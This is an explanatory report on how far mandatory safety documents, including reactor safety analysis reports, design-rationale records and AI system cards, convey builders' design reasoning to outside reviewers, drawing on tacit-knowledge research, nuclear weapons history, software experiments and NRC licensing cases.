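# Mandatory safety documents and how much of the builders' design knowledge they pass to outside reviewers

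## What safety documents record and what their authors know

Safety documentation is the written record that the builders of a hazardous technology give to the people who must decide whether it is safe enough to use. A company that wants to run a reactor describes the plant and analyzes its possible accidents. A drug company reports its trials, and a supplier of airliner software keeps its requirements, code and test results for inspection. Developers of advanced AI systems now publish similar documents. In this report, a "reviewer" is anyone outside the team that built the technology who has to judge whether the safety claim holds, such as a regulator, an independent researcher or an evaluator under contract.

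Outside reviewers start at a disadvantage because the builders have spent years with the system and know a good deal that the documents leave out, such as why an engineer dropped an earlier design or which test result looked odd. Some people conclude that AI safety work therefore has to stay with the builders. They assume both that reviewers cannot judge safety without this knowledge and that nobody can write it down, and either assumption could be false.

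### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define explicit and tacit knowledge in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without its author. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put fully into words, and that perhaps nobody could. When a reviewer finds something missing from a safety document, the builders may have left it out, or there may be no way to write it down.

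Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, popularized the idea. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to ride a bicycle or swim. Polanyi also had a political purpose. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) recounts that he feared state planning of research. If the knowledge science depends on is personal, no government can possess it, and only people who have done research can manage it. The concept therefore served early on as a case for letting practitioners govern themselves, which is close to the claim about builders and safety. That origin doesn't make the idea wrong, but it is a reason to ask which knowledge people mean when they invoke it.

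The sociologist Harry Collins offers the most useful classification of tacit knowledge. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book on the subject, divides it by what prevents people from writing it down.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or because it doesn't occur to them that the listener needs it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives an example from Iran's uranium programme. Many of its centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves, and the engineers could not see why. The technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to wreck a rotor spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. A one-line instruction to wear fabric gloves would have prevented these failures.

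Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as keeping a bicycle upright. By Polanyi's formula, a rider tipping over by an angle α at speed v should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by the formula, though a robot with fast reactions might. Scientists can therefore make the skill explicit in principle, even if nobody learns to ride by reading the result.

Collective tacit knowledge is what people pick up only by belonging to a group. In Collins's example, engineers can mechanise much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because the community that eats and sells bread holds that standard. Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit by small steps from what anyone now understands. "Safe enough" looks like a similar standard, but the group that holds it could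 as easily be a profession or a regulator's staff as the building team.

Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to someone who lacks them, because the remedy for each is to talk to a person who knows. When a reviewer gets stuck on a report and then learns the answer in a ten-minute call, that answer could have been written down, and somebody probably forgot to include it.

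Sometimes a safety document leaves out design knowledge because the builders don't have it themselves. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, and found that no scientist managed it from written sources alone. Success depended partly on keeping an electrical lead at the top of the device short. Builders who copied a working laser copied the short lead too, without knowing that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's book, objects that this can hardly count as tacit knowledge, since no one seems to have known anything about the lead. The objection is a good one, and it matters for safety reviews. A design may be safe or unsafe for reasons its builders have never noticed, and then only a test will help a reviewer, since those reasons won't come up in the builders' documents or conversation.

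### Four kinds of content

Mandatory safety documents hold four kinds of content. An invented example of a relief valve on a steam vessel can show how they differ. The vessel can withstand 20 bar of pressure, and the valve opens at 16 bar to let steam escape.

The setting of 16 bar is description, a record of what the builders made. If they tested thirty valves and every one opened between 15.7 and 16.3 bar, those results would be evidence. The reasons explain why the builders chose 16. The vessel reaches 13 bar in normal running, so a valve set at 14 would have vented steam on ordinary days and worn out. Pressure also keeps rising briefly after a valve starts to open, so a setting of 18 would have left too little room below 20. Engineers call this kind of account, which includes the rejected alternatives, the design rationale.

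The designer thinks 16 is right, but she has some doubts about the tests because all thirty valves were new. At an earlier plant, she saw mineral scale build up on valves until they stuck. She has no figures for this, but she would want someone to inspect these valves after two years instead of five.

An inspector can use the description to check that the valve on the vessel is the one in the file, and a reviewer can use the evidence to check that it opens when it should. If the owner later decides to run the vessel at 15 bar, the description and test results will still be true, but only someone who has the reasons for the valve's setting can see at once that it no longer makes sense. A reviewer who knows that the designer was worried about scale can tell which test to ask for next.

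This division differs from the one between tacit and explicit knowledge. The reasons for 16 bar fit in two sentences and the worry about scale fits in one. If the reasons for 16 bar are missing from the file, it is because nobody wrote them down. Experimenters have measured how well readers can work out such reasons for themselves. A designer's trained eye for a valve that looks wrong is hard to put into writing. But when a safety document contains no doubts, the difficulty of putting them into words is seldom the most likely explanation. The form may have had no space for them, or the company may have preferred not to print them.

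### The case from nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi went further, arguing that nuclear weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that, if designers stopped work for a couple of generations, their successors would have to reinvent the bomb even if they had the old documents.

Some of their evidence comes from the history of Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory. By early 1943 physicists had essentially worked out the idea of the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had supposed that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems, and the first building plans allowed for a few dozen people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Much of their work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

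The designers' own testimony supports this. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. By then, designers' computer models ran to as many as a million lines of code, yet designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield came within 25 percent of it. They said that a newcomer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful. One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". In production, engineers preparing metal surfaces for bonding found no instrument that matched the human eye at spotting the slightly hazy sheen of clean metal.

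The last body of evidence comes from countries that tried to build an atomic bomb after the United States. The Soviet Union set out to copy the first American plutonium bomb, using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, and the project's leader said his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had both written information and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it still took five years and changed the design.

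Many of the designers who say that only experience will do were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so they had an interest in saying so. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that neither the laboratory members who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge. The national histories are harder to interpret. Every programme abroad had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so nobody can say how long the design work alone would have taken. The theory also suggests that France, which had neither a design to copy nor veterans of an earlier design team, should have taken longer than Britain, but both took about five years. The hardest fact to reconcile with the theory is that the first tests abroad all seem to have worked, while the embarrassing early failures came at Livermore, the second American laboratory, whose cleared staff could read the Los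 Alamos files. But Livermore had deliberately tried a novel material in place of the proven design, so its failures are weak evidence about what documents can convey.

Dennis draws a more modest conclusion from the same record. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and costlier but does not stop it. He also points out that techniques come to depend less on tacit knowledge over time. The standard method of copying DNA once needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, and now a purchased machine does it. Knowledge that outsiders cannot get from documents in one decade may be written in a manual or built into a machine in the next.

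### Rebuilding and reviewing

Nearly everyone in this history was trying to make a bomb. Rebuilding a device means solving every practical problem in it, including the ones nobody thought to mention. A reviewer, however, can reject a safety claim after finding just one gap that matters. For example, a reviewer who cannot machine a valve can still ask why all thirty test valves were new.

Livermore's first nuclear device failed so badly that it left its test tower standing, and photographers from Los Alamos recorded the scene. They could see that it had failed without having taken part in Livermore's design work. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe testing as an impersonal constraint on designers, because people could seldom dispute that a device had fizzled, even if they could argue at length about why.

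Another example in MacKenzie's book is the VIPER microchip, which British defence researchers developed for uses where a fault could be dangerous. The press repeated the claim that mathematics had proved the design free of errors. Computer scientists at Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, sharply criticised that claim, and sales fell far short of what one firm licensing the technology had expected. This was a safety claim, though an unusually easy one for outsiders to challenge, because a mathematical proof is about as explicit as knowledge gets.

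The same research, however, also describes reviews that drew on the builders' own sort of judgement. Inside the weapons laboratories, colleagues with long experience of tests reviewed younger designers' results. When a factory found a nick or scratch on a component, the designers judged whether it mattered; at Livermore in the late 1980s they handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. A senior figure at Los Alamos imagined a team finding, twenty years on, that a stored weapon had changed in appearance, and wondered whether anyone could still say reliably that it was safe. Nobody could settle any of these questions by setting off the weapon. Reviewers probably need the builders' tacit knowledge most when they have no data or tests of their own.

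Collins and Robert Evans describe a middle position between building a thing and only reading about it, which they call interactional expertise. American Scientist (2008), reviewing their book *Rethinking Expertise*, explains it as being able to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". People acquire it by spending time with experts, and Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, treats expertise in general as something that comes from such socialisation. If so, a good reviewer may never need to have built a reactor or an AI model, but may need long acquaintance with people who have, which a safety file alone will not provide.

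The distinction between reviewing a design and rebuilding it determines what the evidence in each later case can show. If reviewing took the same skills as rebuilding, a regulator could only hire builders or trust them. The sociologist John Downer has argued that aviation regulators in practice judge the manufacturer's people because they cannot fully judge the machine. If reviewing takes less skill, the remaining questions are the practical ones of which pages and data reviewers need and how much access to staff.

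### Why regulators ask for documents

Regulators would have reason to demand documents even if nobody learned much engineering from them. A signed document makes someone answerable, so when a valve sticks, investigators can find out who said it would not, and on what grounds. A document also gives inspectors a fixed description to compare the plant with, whereas a spoken explanation changes with the speaker and over time. The nick on a weapon component, for example, counts as a defect only because the part has a specification.

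Writing safety documents also makes engineers examine their own work. An engineer who has to describe how she tested the valves may notice for the first time that all of them were new. People other than reviewers also depend on these documents. MacKenzie cites an automatic hoist that killed a maintenance electrician in Britain in 1988. The supplier had provided neither a protective enclosure that would cut the power nor an operating or maintenance manual.

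A company can write a safety document that commits it firmly to a claim but gives the reader no way to tell whether the claim is true.

The main types of document differ in what they ask the builders to put on the page:

| Document | What it is |
|---|---|
| Safety analysis report | A reactor applicant's description of the plant and analysis of how it behaves in accidents |
| Software life-cycle data | The plans, requirements, code and test records that developers of airborne software produce under the standard DO-178C |
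| Aircraft certification documents | The plans, analyses and test reports with which a manufacturer shows that an aircraft meets the rules |
| Clinical study report | The full report of a drug trial that a company submits to regulators, far longer than a journal article |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use |
| System card | An AI developer's report, published with a model, on its abilities, tests and safeguards |
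| Risk report | An AI developer's argument about how large a given risk from its models is |

The question for each document is what a reviewer could learn about safety from reading it alone, and what the reviewer had to get from raw data, questions to the builders or new tests. Where information was missing, it also matters whether the builders were unable to write it down or just didn't.

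## Experiments on recovering design reasons from documents

By the 1990s, researchers had developed several notations for recording design rationale, and a few had begun to test whether such records help people who did not work on the design. The tests are small, and nearly all concern software. The participants wanted to reuse or change a design, not to decide whether it was safe. Still, the tests show fairly directly how much of a design's reasoning a reader can recover from documents.

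### The questions designers asked

Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, studied designers who were reusing an earlier design. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, the documents described the solution to a mechanical engineering problem and the reasons for the design decisions. The designers found answers to 41 percent of their questions in these documents. They could learn why the original team had made a decision and what alternatives it had. Their unanswered questions included some about the properties of interfaces between parts and how the device worked.

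Those failures came from gaps in the description, not in the reasons. A specification or drawing normally covers such details, so readers who also had the ordinary design file might have done better.

Accounts of the study differ. *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) describes it as a study of maintenance on a nine-month-old software project. The 41 percent also appears elsewhere as a share of only the questions about reasons. If that version is right, the result is much worse for documents, because readers failed to find more than half of the reasons they wanted in a record written to supply them. In either version, an unanswered question doesn't show that the knowledge was tacit, since someone who knew the device could probably have explained in a sentence or two how two of its parts connected.

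### Changing a design without its designers

Bratthall and colleagues (2000) asked seventeen people from industry and universities to predict what a set of realistic changes would affect in two complex embedded systems (computer systems built into larger machines). The researchers compared their performance with and without a document, written retrospectively, that explained why the software was structured as it was. People with the document were significantly faster and more often correct for one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive.

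Falessi and colleagues ran a larger experiment with fifty master's students in Rome. The students took over an invented hospital software project at the start of its second round of development. The requirements had changed, and the original designers were no longer available to answer questions. Each student had to revisit two earlier decisions. The file gave only the designers' choice for one decision, but for the other it also gave their reasons, as scores.

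The scoring rule comes from an existing cost-benefit method. The designers give each goal i a weight wᵢ for its importance, and give each option a score fᵢ for how well it meets that goal. The benefit of an option is the sum of the products:

benefit = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose a team is choosing how nurses log in to a handheld device, and gives fast login a weight of 3 and low cost a weight of 5. A fingerprint scanner scores 5 for speed and 1 for cost, for a total of 3×5 + 5×1 = 20. A password scores 2 and 5, for a total of 31, so the team picks the password. If the hospital later raises the weight of fast login to 9, the scanner gets 50 and the password 43. A newcomer with the table can see that the password is no longer the better choice, and why, while one who knows only that the team chose passwords would have to redo the comparison from scratch.

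The students made significantly more correct decisions when they had the reasons, both alone and in teams, and took about as long as without them. But the record suited the test unusually well, because the experimenters changed requirements, business partnerships and available technology, and the tables covered much the same things. The tables had no row for, say, whether anyone had tried the scanner with gloved hands.

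Later work has not settled much. Dorado and Hurtado (2019), in *Documenting architectural rationale using source code annotations*, asked four software engineers to modify a Connect Four game of about 1,660 lines. All four had a document describing the program's architecture, and two also had notes in the code giving the design reasons. Those two scored higher on understanding but were no faster and no more effective. With two people in each group, differences in individual skill could easily hide any effect of the notes. The understanding score also depended partly on how well participants documented their own changes, which the two groups did with different tools. According to *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, which describes an experiment with ten experienced software architects, very few studies give evidence on whether more rationale leads to better quality.

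### The theory in the programmer's head

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that no amount of documentation would be enough. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they work, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He called this understanding a "theory", a sense of the word he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People with a theory of an activity can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why it is there and how best to modify it when needs change.

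His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second group wanted to adapt a good compiler written by a first group to a slightly larger language and a different machine. It got the annotated program, a good deal of written design discussion and personal advice from the first group, then proposed how to make the additions. In several major cases, the first group instantly saw that the proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible under the additions but no longer effective.

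Naur explains the failure by arguing that, to change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He holds that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. He concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from its documents alone is "strictly impossible". In the same paragraph he makes a weaker and more believable claim, that people might attempt it in exceptional cases, at high cost and with the risk of ending up with a different theory from the original programmers'.

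The compiler case is evidence against running safety reviews on documents alone. The second group was highly motivated and had the relevant facts in writing, yet it missed them. The first group in effect reviewed the second group's changes, and it did so quickly because it had built the compiler. But it was judging whether the changes fitted the compiler's structure, and Naur accepts that several versions of a change can all behave correctly while some fit the structure badly. An outsider could have checked much of the behaviour by running test programs, although a tangled structure also makes later mistakes more likely.

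The evidence is also thin. Naur relied on two cases that he knew from his own experience or from people close to the work. He complained that nobody had properly tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but his own view had not been tested that way either. He also concluded that programmers deserved permanent posts and a status like that of engineers and lawyers, so his argument from unwritten knowledge, like Polanyi's, supported the standing of the people who had that knowledge.

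### A rationale written afterwards

A year later, in *A Rational Design Process*, Parnas and Clements were equally unflattering about how designers work but more hopeful about documents. They argued that no software team moves in an orderly way from requirements to finished program, because customers don't know exactly what they want and details that emerge late force the team to backtrack. Designers may also want to try a favourite idea or reuse old code to save money. The reasons given in a tidy design document are therefore partly reconstructed.

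Parnas and Clements advise teams to "fake it" by writing the documents they would have produced if they had worked in the ideal order. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a clean proof in place of the tortuous one they found first, because readers care whether the theorem is true rather than how it was discovered. Parnas and Clements also record every alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons for both decisions, although an ideal process would not need this record. If information is missing, they note the gap where the information belongs.

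Their evidence is a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. Years after the software went into service, the organisation that tested it still used the document extensively to choose its tests. This work is close to a safety reviewer's, but it is a single case, and Parnas had helped to write the document.

The comparison with proofs works less well for safety. A reader can check a proof line by line without knowing its history, but a safety claim usually depends partly on the builders' judgement, and their past mistakes are evidence about that judgement. Suppose the builders of the relief valve first set it at 17 bar, saw the pressure climb too high in a test, and changed the setting to 16. Parnas and Clements would have them revise the documents so that 16 looked like the original design. The reasons given for 16 could all be sound, but unless the entry on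 the rejected setting mentioned the test, a reviewer would not learn that the builders had misjudged how far the pressure would rise.

Parnas and Clements claim only that good documents free newcomers from depending "completely" on the old staff. The experiments are consistent with that. The Rome students, who had nobody to ask, still made better decisions with the reasons than without them. In the study by Bratthall and colleagues, a rationale written after the event helped with one of the two systems. Neither result shows that the readers came to understand the design as its creators did, which Naur thought impossible.

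### Why designers leave reasons out

Engineers seldom write their reasons down, mainly because they do the extra work and someone else benefits, perhaps years later. *Design Rationale*, a project description from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes recording as an additional task, done with a tool that designers often see as getting in the way. It concludes that the benefits of recording have to outweigh the effort. In *Perceptions of Design Rationale*, Jørgensen and Aboulafia had 23 students try one method on a design task for two weeks. The students could generally make good use of it, though their impressions were mixed.

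Working designers were less receptive. Sutcliffe and Ryan taught a notation to about twelve software designers at one company. In it, a team lists the questions a design must settle, the options for each and the criteria for choosing. The group then had fifteen minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet that must not cause explosions. The designers spent 31 percent of their discussion on the notation itself, more than on any other topic, though its novelty probably explains much of that. They also had trouble fitting their thoughts into it. When the worry arose that a year of software work might not be worthwhile for a contract of that size, it was recorded on the diagram as a preference for low costs, so a later reader would not see the doubt behind that criterion.

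Eight months later, none of the designers had used the notation again. Five of the seven who replied said they had had no opportunity, and no manager had pressed them to use it. None expected to use it in future, partly because it took too much time for the benefit they got from it.

Falessi, Briand and colleagues, in *The value of design rationale information*, judge that full rationale is typically not cost-effective to write, maintain or even read. Authors therefore have to guess what readers will want to know, and they are badly placed to do so. Parnas and Clements describe a "myopia" in documents that people write near the end of a project. By then the authors have lived with the system so long that they take the major decisions for granted and record the small details they are afraid of forgetting. Parnas and Clements propose that authors list the questions a document must answer before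 they write it, but this helps only with questions that somebody thought of.

A company that needs a licence gains directly from writing safety documents, but a legal duty to write them doesn't ensure that they are useful. Parnas and Clements complain that most programmers write documentation as an afterthought, "only because some bureaucrat requires it", and that expecting it to be useless makes it so. Even in the nuclear industry, which produces a lot of paperwork, some reactor owners later found that they had lost the design reasons for parts of their plants.

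### Readers with more time and power

A regulator has advantages that the people in these experiments lacked. Dorado and Hurtado allowed 140 minutes for all their tasks, while a regulator may have months and a staff of specialists. A regulator can also ask the builders when the file has no answer, as the AI evaluator METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting. Karsenty's designers could have used such access to ask about the 59 percent of their questions that the documents left unanswered. In this respect, the experiments probably understate what a persistent reviewer can learn.

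In other respects, the experiments may overstate how much readers can recover from documents. The researchers who prepared the records wanted to find out whether readers could use them, whereas a company seeking approval may prefer to leave its doubts out. Some of the designs were tiny. The Connect Four game is less than a hundredth the size of an industrial monitoring system that Naur describes, which ran to about 200,000 lines. The programmers responsible for running that system at particular sites had its documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they still regularly had problems that the producer's specialists could easily solve.

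The programmers' task also differed from a safety reviewer's. A programmer who misunderstands a design often finds out when the changed program fails, but a reviewer who wrongly accepts a reason may not find out until there is an accident. None of these experiments measured whether readers could spot a dangerous decision, so they do not show whether a persuasive written reason makes reviewers more likely to find a flaw or more willing to overlook it.

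## Safety analysis reports for US reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs reviewers to search design documents for dangerous decisions, and it can refuse a licence if the documents contain too little information for the review. The main document is the safety analysis report, in which the company describes its plant and possible accidents. Years after a plant opened, its operator's own engineers often had to work from the same report, and many could not tell from it why the plant was built as it was.

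### What the regulation requires

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.34, requires a company to write a preliminary safety analysis report before it may build a reactor and a final report before it may operate the reactor. The regulation's full text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Much of the required content describes the site, the materials, the general layout and each system from the reactor core to waste handling. Applicants must also supply evidence, such as weather records and an analysis of how well emergency cooling would work if the reactor lost its coolant. For performance requirements, the final report must also give reasons, stating "the bases, with technical justification therefor". If a pump has to deliver 2,000 litres a minute, a reader should be able to learn why 1,500 would not be enough. The report also presents the plant's design bases,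 which US law defines as the functions each component must perform and the values that bound its design. But these general requirements don't make a company list the designs it rejected or explain how it chose between two that would both have passed.

The regulation requires the company to identify in the preliminary report any component that still needs research to confirm that its design is adequate, describe that research, and show that it will be finished before construction ends. The final report then gives the results. This is an unusually direct way to get builders to admit what they don't know, but it covers only questions that the company itself considers open. The relief valve designer's worry about mineral scale could have appeared in this part of the report only if her employer had agreed that the matter was unresolved.

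### One accident, from inputs to limit

In one accident analysis in the report, the applicant must assume that radioactive material has escaped from the reactor core into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, with the plant at its highest planned power. The applicant makes this assumption without arguing about whether the core could be damaged. It then calculates how much material would leak into the surrounding area and what dose people nearby would receive.

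A person at the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor where the operator controls access, must not receive more than 25 rem in any two-hour period. The same limit applies to a person at the outer edge of a larger "low population zone" for the entire time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. The rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for harm to the body, and 25 rem is about forty times what an average American receives in a year. Regulators use the figure to judge designs and do not regard it as an acceptable dose for the public.

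A simplified calculation for the two-hour limit, with invented numbers and only one radioactive substance, iodine-131, looks like this:

dose = I × r × a × l × d × b × c

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Iodine-131 in the core | 3 × 10¹⁸ becquerels (decays per second) |
| r | Share that escapes into the containment | 0.4 |
| a | Share still airborne after water sprays wash some of it out | 0.25 |
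| l | Share of the containment's air that leaks out in two hours, at 0.1 percent a day | 0.000083 |
| d | Dilution by the wind on the way to the boundary | 0.001 seconds per cubic metre |
| b | Breathing rate | 0.00035 cubic metres per second |
| c | Dose per becquerel inhaled | 9 × 10⁻⁷ rem |

The product is about 7.9 rem, so the plant passes. A real analysis covers many substances, follows them hour by hour, and adds the radiation people receive directly from the cloud.

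A reader who has never seen the plant can learn a lot from these seven numbers. Without the sprays, *a* rises to 1 and the dose to 31.5 rem, which is over the limit, so the plant needs the sprays to pass. It would still pass if the containment leaked three times as fast, but not four times as fast.

The calculation describes the core inventory, the sprays and the containment. Its dilution figure rests on evidence from weather records, and the operator has to be able to demonstrate the leak rate. The calculation also gives part of the reason for that rate. It shows why the containment may not leak at 0.4 percent a day, but not why the builders chose 0.1 when 0.3 would have been enough. The builders' judgement is hardest to see. An engineer who had watched spray nozzles clog might think the spray figure of 0.25 optimistic, but the reader would see the same figure whether or not the engineer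 trusted it.

For conventional water-cooled reactors, the assumed release, r, comes from NRC guidance, not from the builders' judgement. Reviewers therefore don't need the designers' sense of how likely a core is to melt, because the regulator sets a harsh assumption that anyone can apply. But a plant that passes this fixed test might still have a different weakness that its designers privately worry about more.

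### How the NRC reviews a report

NRC staff work from a public manual, the Standard Review Plan. For each section of the safety analysis report, it lists what to check, which criteria to apply and what conclusion the reviewer must be able to support. It in effect gives reactor companies the list of questions that Parnas and Clements wanted authors to draw up before writing.

When the report doesn't answer a question, the staff send the company a written request for additional information. They also conduct audits, examining calculations in the company's files and talking to the engineers responsible. The company doesn't have to put everything in the report. The nuclear industry's trade association explains in its guidance that substantial information supports the design bases and that some of it stays with the company (NEI, 2000).

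For selected accidents, the NRC also runs its own computer models. If its program gave 20 rem in the example above, where the company reported 7.9, the staff would know something was wrong before anyone explained the design to them. These runs check the arithmetic and the modelling well, but the inputs less well. If both programs used 0.25 for the sprays and the true figure was 0.9, both would give the same wrong answer. To catch that mistake, a reviewer would have to ask for the spray tests.

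Reviewers also have unwritten knowledge. NRC's *Design Control*, a booklet for inspectors, was part of an effort to teach new staff what experienced inspectors had learned. A regulator can therefore lose its ability to judge even a good report.

### The Oklo application

In March 2020 the company Oklo applied to build and operate the Aurora, a small reactor in Idaho. It was a "fast" reactor, which does not use water to slow its neutrons as ordinary plants do. Reviewers could not reuse the accident assumed for earlier water-cooled plants, so Oklo had to justify its own choice of the worst accident to plan for.

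The NRC staff told Oklo in June 2020, while deciding whether to accept its application for review, that they needed more information. That September, according to NRC's *Combined License Application Documents for Aurora*, they sent written questions about which parts of the plant counted as safety equipment and planned an audit on the worst credible accident. Oklo replied to the questions at the end of October. In 2021 it submitted revised reports on its methods for accident analysis and licensing, and the staff again identified missing information. The NRC's letter denying the application lists these exchanges and several public meetings.

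The NRC denied Oklo's application for the Aurora reactor on 6 January 2022. In its press release, the NRC (2022) blamed Oklo's "failure to provide information on several key topics" and said the company was free to apply again. GAIN's *NRC Denies Oklo Combined License Application* (2022), a notice from a nuclear innovation programme at Idaho National Laboratory, points out that the NRC made no finding about the reactor's safety. The reviewers did not have enough information to judge whether the Aurora was safe.

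World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application* quotes Oklo as saying that this was the first combined licence application the NRC had accepted for an advanced plant, so there were "many new things for all to learn". That is a fair point, since the NRC had developed its procedures around large water-cooled reactors. But unwritten knowledge is a poor explanation for the gaps in the application, because nearly 22 months of questions, audits and meetings should have brought out anything Oklo's engineers knew but had forgotten to write down. Either the company had not done the analyses that the NRC staff wanted, or the two sides disagreed about which analyses a small reactor needed. Under this system an incomplete record counts against the applicant, so the NRC could turn Oklo down without proving that the design was dangerous.

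### How operating plants lost their reasons

The operators of existing reactors already had their licences, and for years few people checked whether their records were complete. That changed after a 1985 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, when the NRC began sending teams to check whether particular safety systems would work if needed. The teams repeatedly found that operators had altered equipment without a firm understanding of how much safety margin the changes used up.

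*An Assessment of Design Control Practices and Design Reconstitution Programs* (Imbro, 1991) describes several of these cases. At Turkey Point in Florida, a backup supply of nitrogen was meant to keep the valves for emergency cooling water working if their compressed air failed. The plant's procedures were based on operators having 15 to 20 minutes before they had to add more nitrogen. Nobody had tested this, and in a later test the supply lasted 6 or 7 minutes. At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, the utility disconnected two of the sixty cells in a safety battery to lower its maximum voltage during charging. It judged the remaining 58 sufficient based on a 1979 estimate of demand, which left out equipment added since then.

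Of these cases, Arkansas Nuclear One most strongly challenges the idea that only builders understand a design. The NRC had approved the plant's emergency water system on condition that it included check valves, which let steam flow in only one direction. Without them, a broken steam pipe combined with the failure of one power supply could have emptied both steam generators and cut off their emergency water. The utility removed the valves from the design because of operational concerns, without considering the effect on safety, even though the NRC had the reason for them on record.

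In 1989 Eugene Imbro's team surveyed six utilities and one reactor vendor, General Electric, spending two or three days with each. The resulting report, NUREG-1397, advised utilities to gather their design information in one place, with an emphasis on what the designers had intended. The NRC later summarised this as the "why" of the design.

The legal term "design bases" caused part of the trouble. Its definition covers functions and values, so some utilities concluded that they needed to keep only those, and not the calculations behind them. In the relief valve example, their records would have shown that the valve protects the vessel and opens at 16 bar, but not why 14 and 18 were wrong. The survey team therefore defined a broader term, "engineering design bases", which covers every constraint on a design, including commercial ones. For example, a utility might choose a large heat exchanger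 so that the reactor cools within 24 hours and can be refuelled sooner. If nobody records that reason, a later engineer may mistake the exchanger's size for a safety requirement or assume that it has spare capacity.

### Why the records were missing

Imbro briefed an NRC advisory committee on the survey in November 1990. The transcript, NRC's *Subcommittee on Plant Operation* (1990), records several explanations for the gaps, few of which have much to do with knowledge that nobody could put into words.

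Many utilities had hired an engineering firm to design their plant, and the contract did not always include the calculations. Imbro summed up their position: "We bought a plant, we didn't buy the design." Vendors considered much of their information proprietary. They might let a utility look at it but not keep it, and they charged heavily to search their files. Other documents had disappeared over 20 or 25 years. Some utilities told the NRC that engineers spent half their hours on a modification looking for documents.

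One gap was closer to tacit knowledge. Carl Michelson, a member of the committee, said that the hardest thing to recover was how a designer had interpreted the regulations. The designer might have had good logic, he said, but "it's just not documented and we never know later". The designer could probably have put even this into words. Michelson wanted the NRC to require such a record in future, so he presumably thought designers could write one.

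Some utilities were spending between $20 million and $60 million to rebuild their files, and Imbro thought that recreating everything at some older plants might cost hundreds of millions. He also warned utilities against handing the whole job to contractors, because much of what the contractors learned would leave with them. People who reconstruct a design gain an understanding of it that others cannot fully get from the finished binders, as Naur would have predicted.

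But the NRC did not think a missing document always made a plant unsafe. Some operators had begun shutting down their reactors when they found a document missing. Paul Shewmon, another committee member, mocked the idea that a plant had been safe while its operators were ignorant but had to close once they knew more. Imbro agreed that a system that had worked for twenty years did not stop working because somebody had lost a calculation. Engineers could look at start-up tests and routine checks instead, and keep the plant running if those gave good grounds for confidence.

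His survey took the same approach to pipe supports. A utility that had lost the calculations for hundreds of them could reanalyse a sample and, if the margins were adequate, leave the rest alone. But it should properly analyse any support it wanted to alter. Test results can often justify leaving equipment as it is, but an engineer who wants to change it needs to know what the original design allowed for.

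In August 1992 the NRC said in a policy statement that nobody should modify a plant without clearly understanding its engineering design bases. It recommended but did not require that every operator assess its records. The following year it proposed a letter asking operators to describe their programmes voluntarily, but dropped it after all but one of the commenters called it unnecessary. By then the agency had also cut back its design inspections, partly because operators had complained about the burden of team inspections and partly because the industry seemed to be dealing with the problem itself.

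### Millstone and the letter of 1996

Voluntary effort was not enough. In 1995 the NRC learned that the operator of Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut was refuelling the reactor in a way that did not match what it had told the agency. *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) summarises the operator's own investigation, which found errors and omissions in the safety analysis report. The plant's procedures for updating the report would not have kept it accurate even if staff had followed them exactly. Staff also didn't fully understand how the licensing documents and the design documents related to each other.

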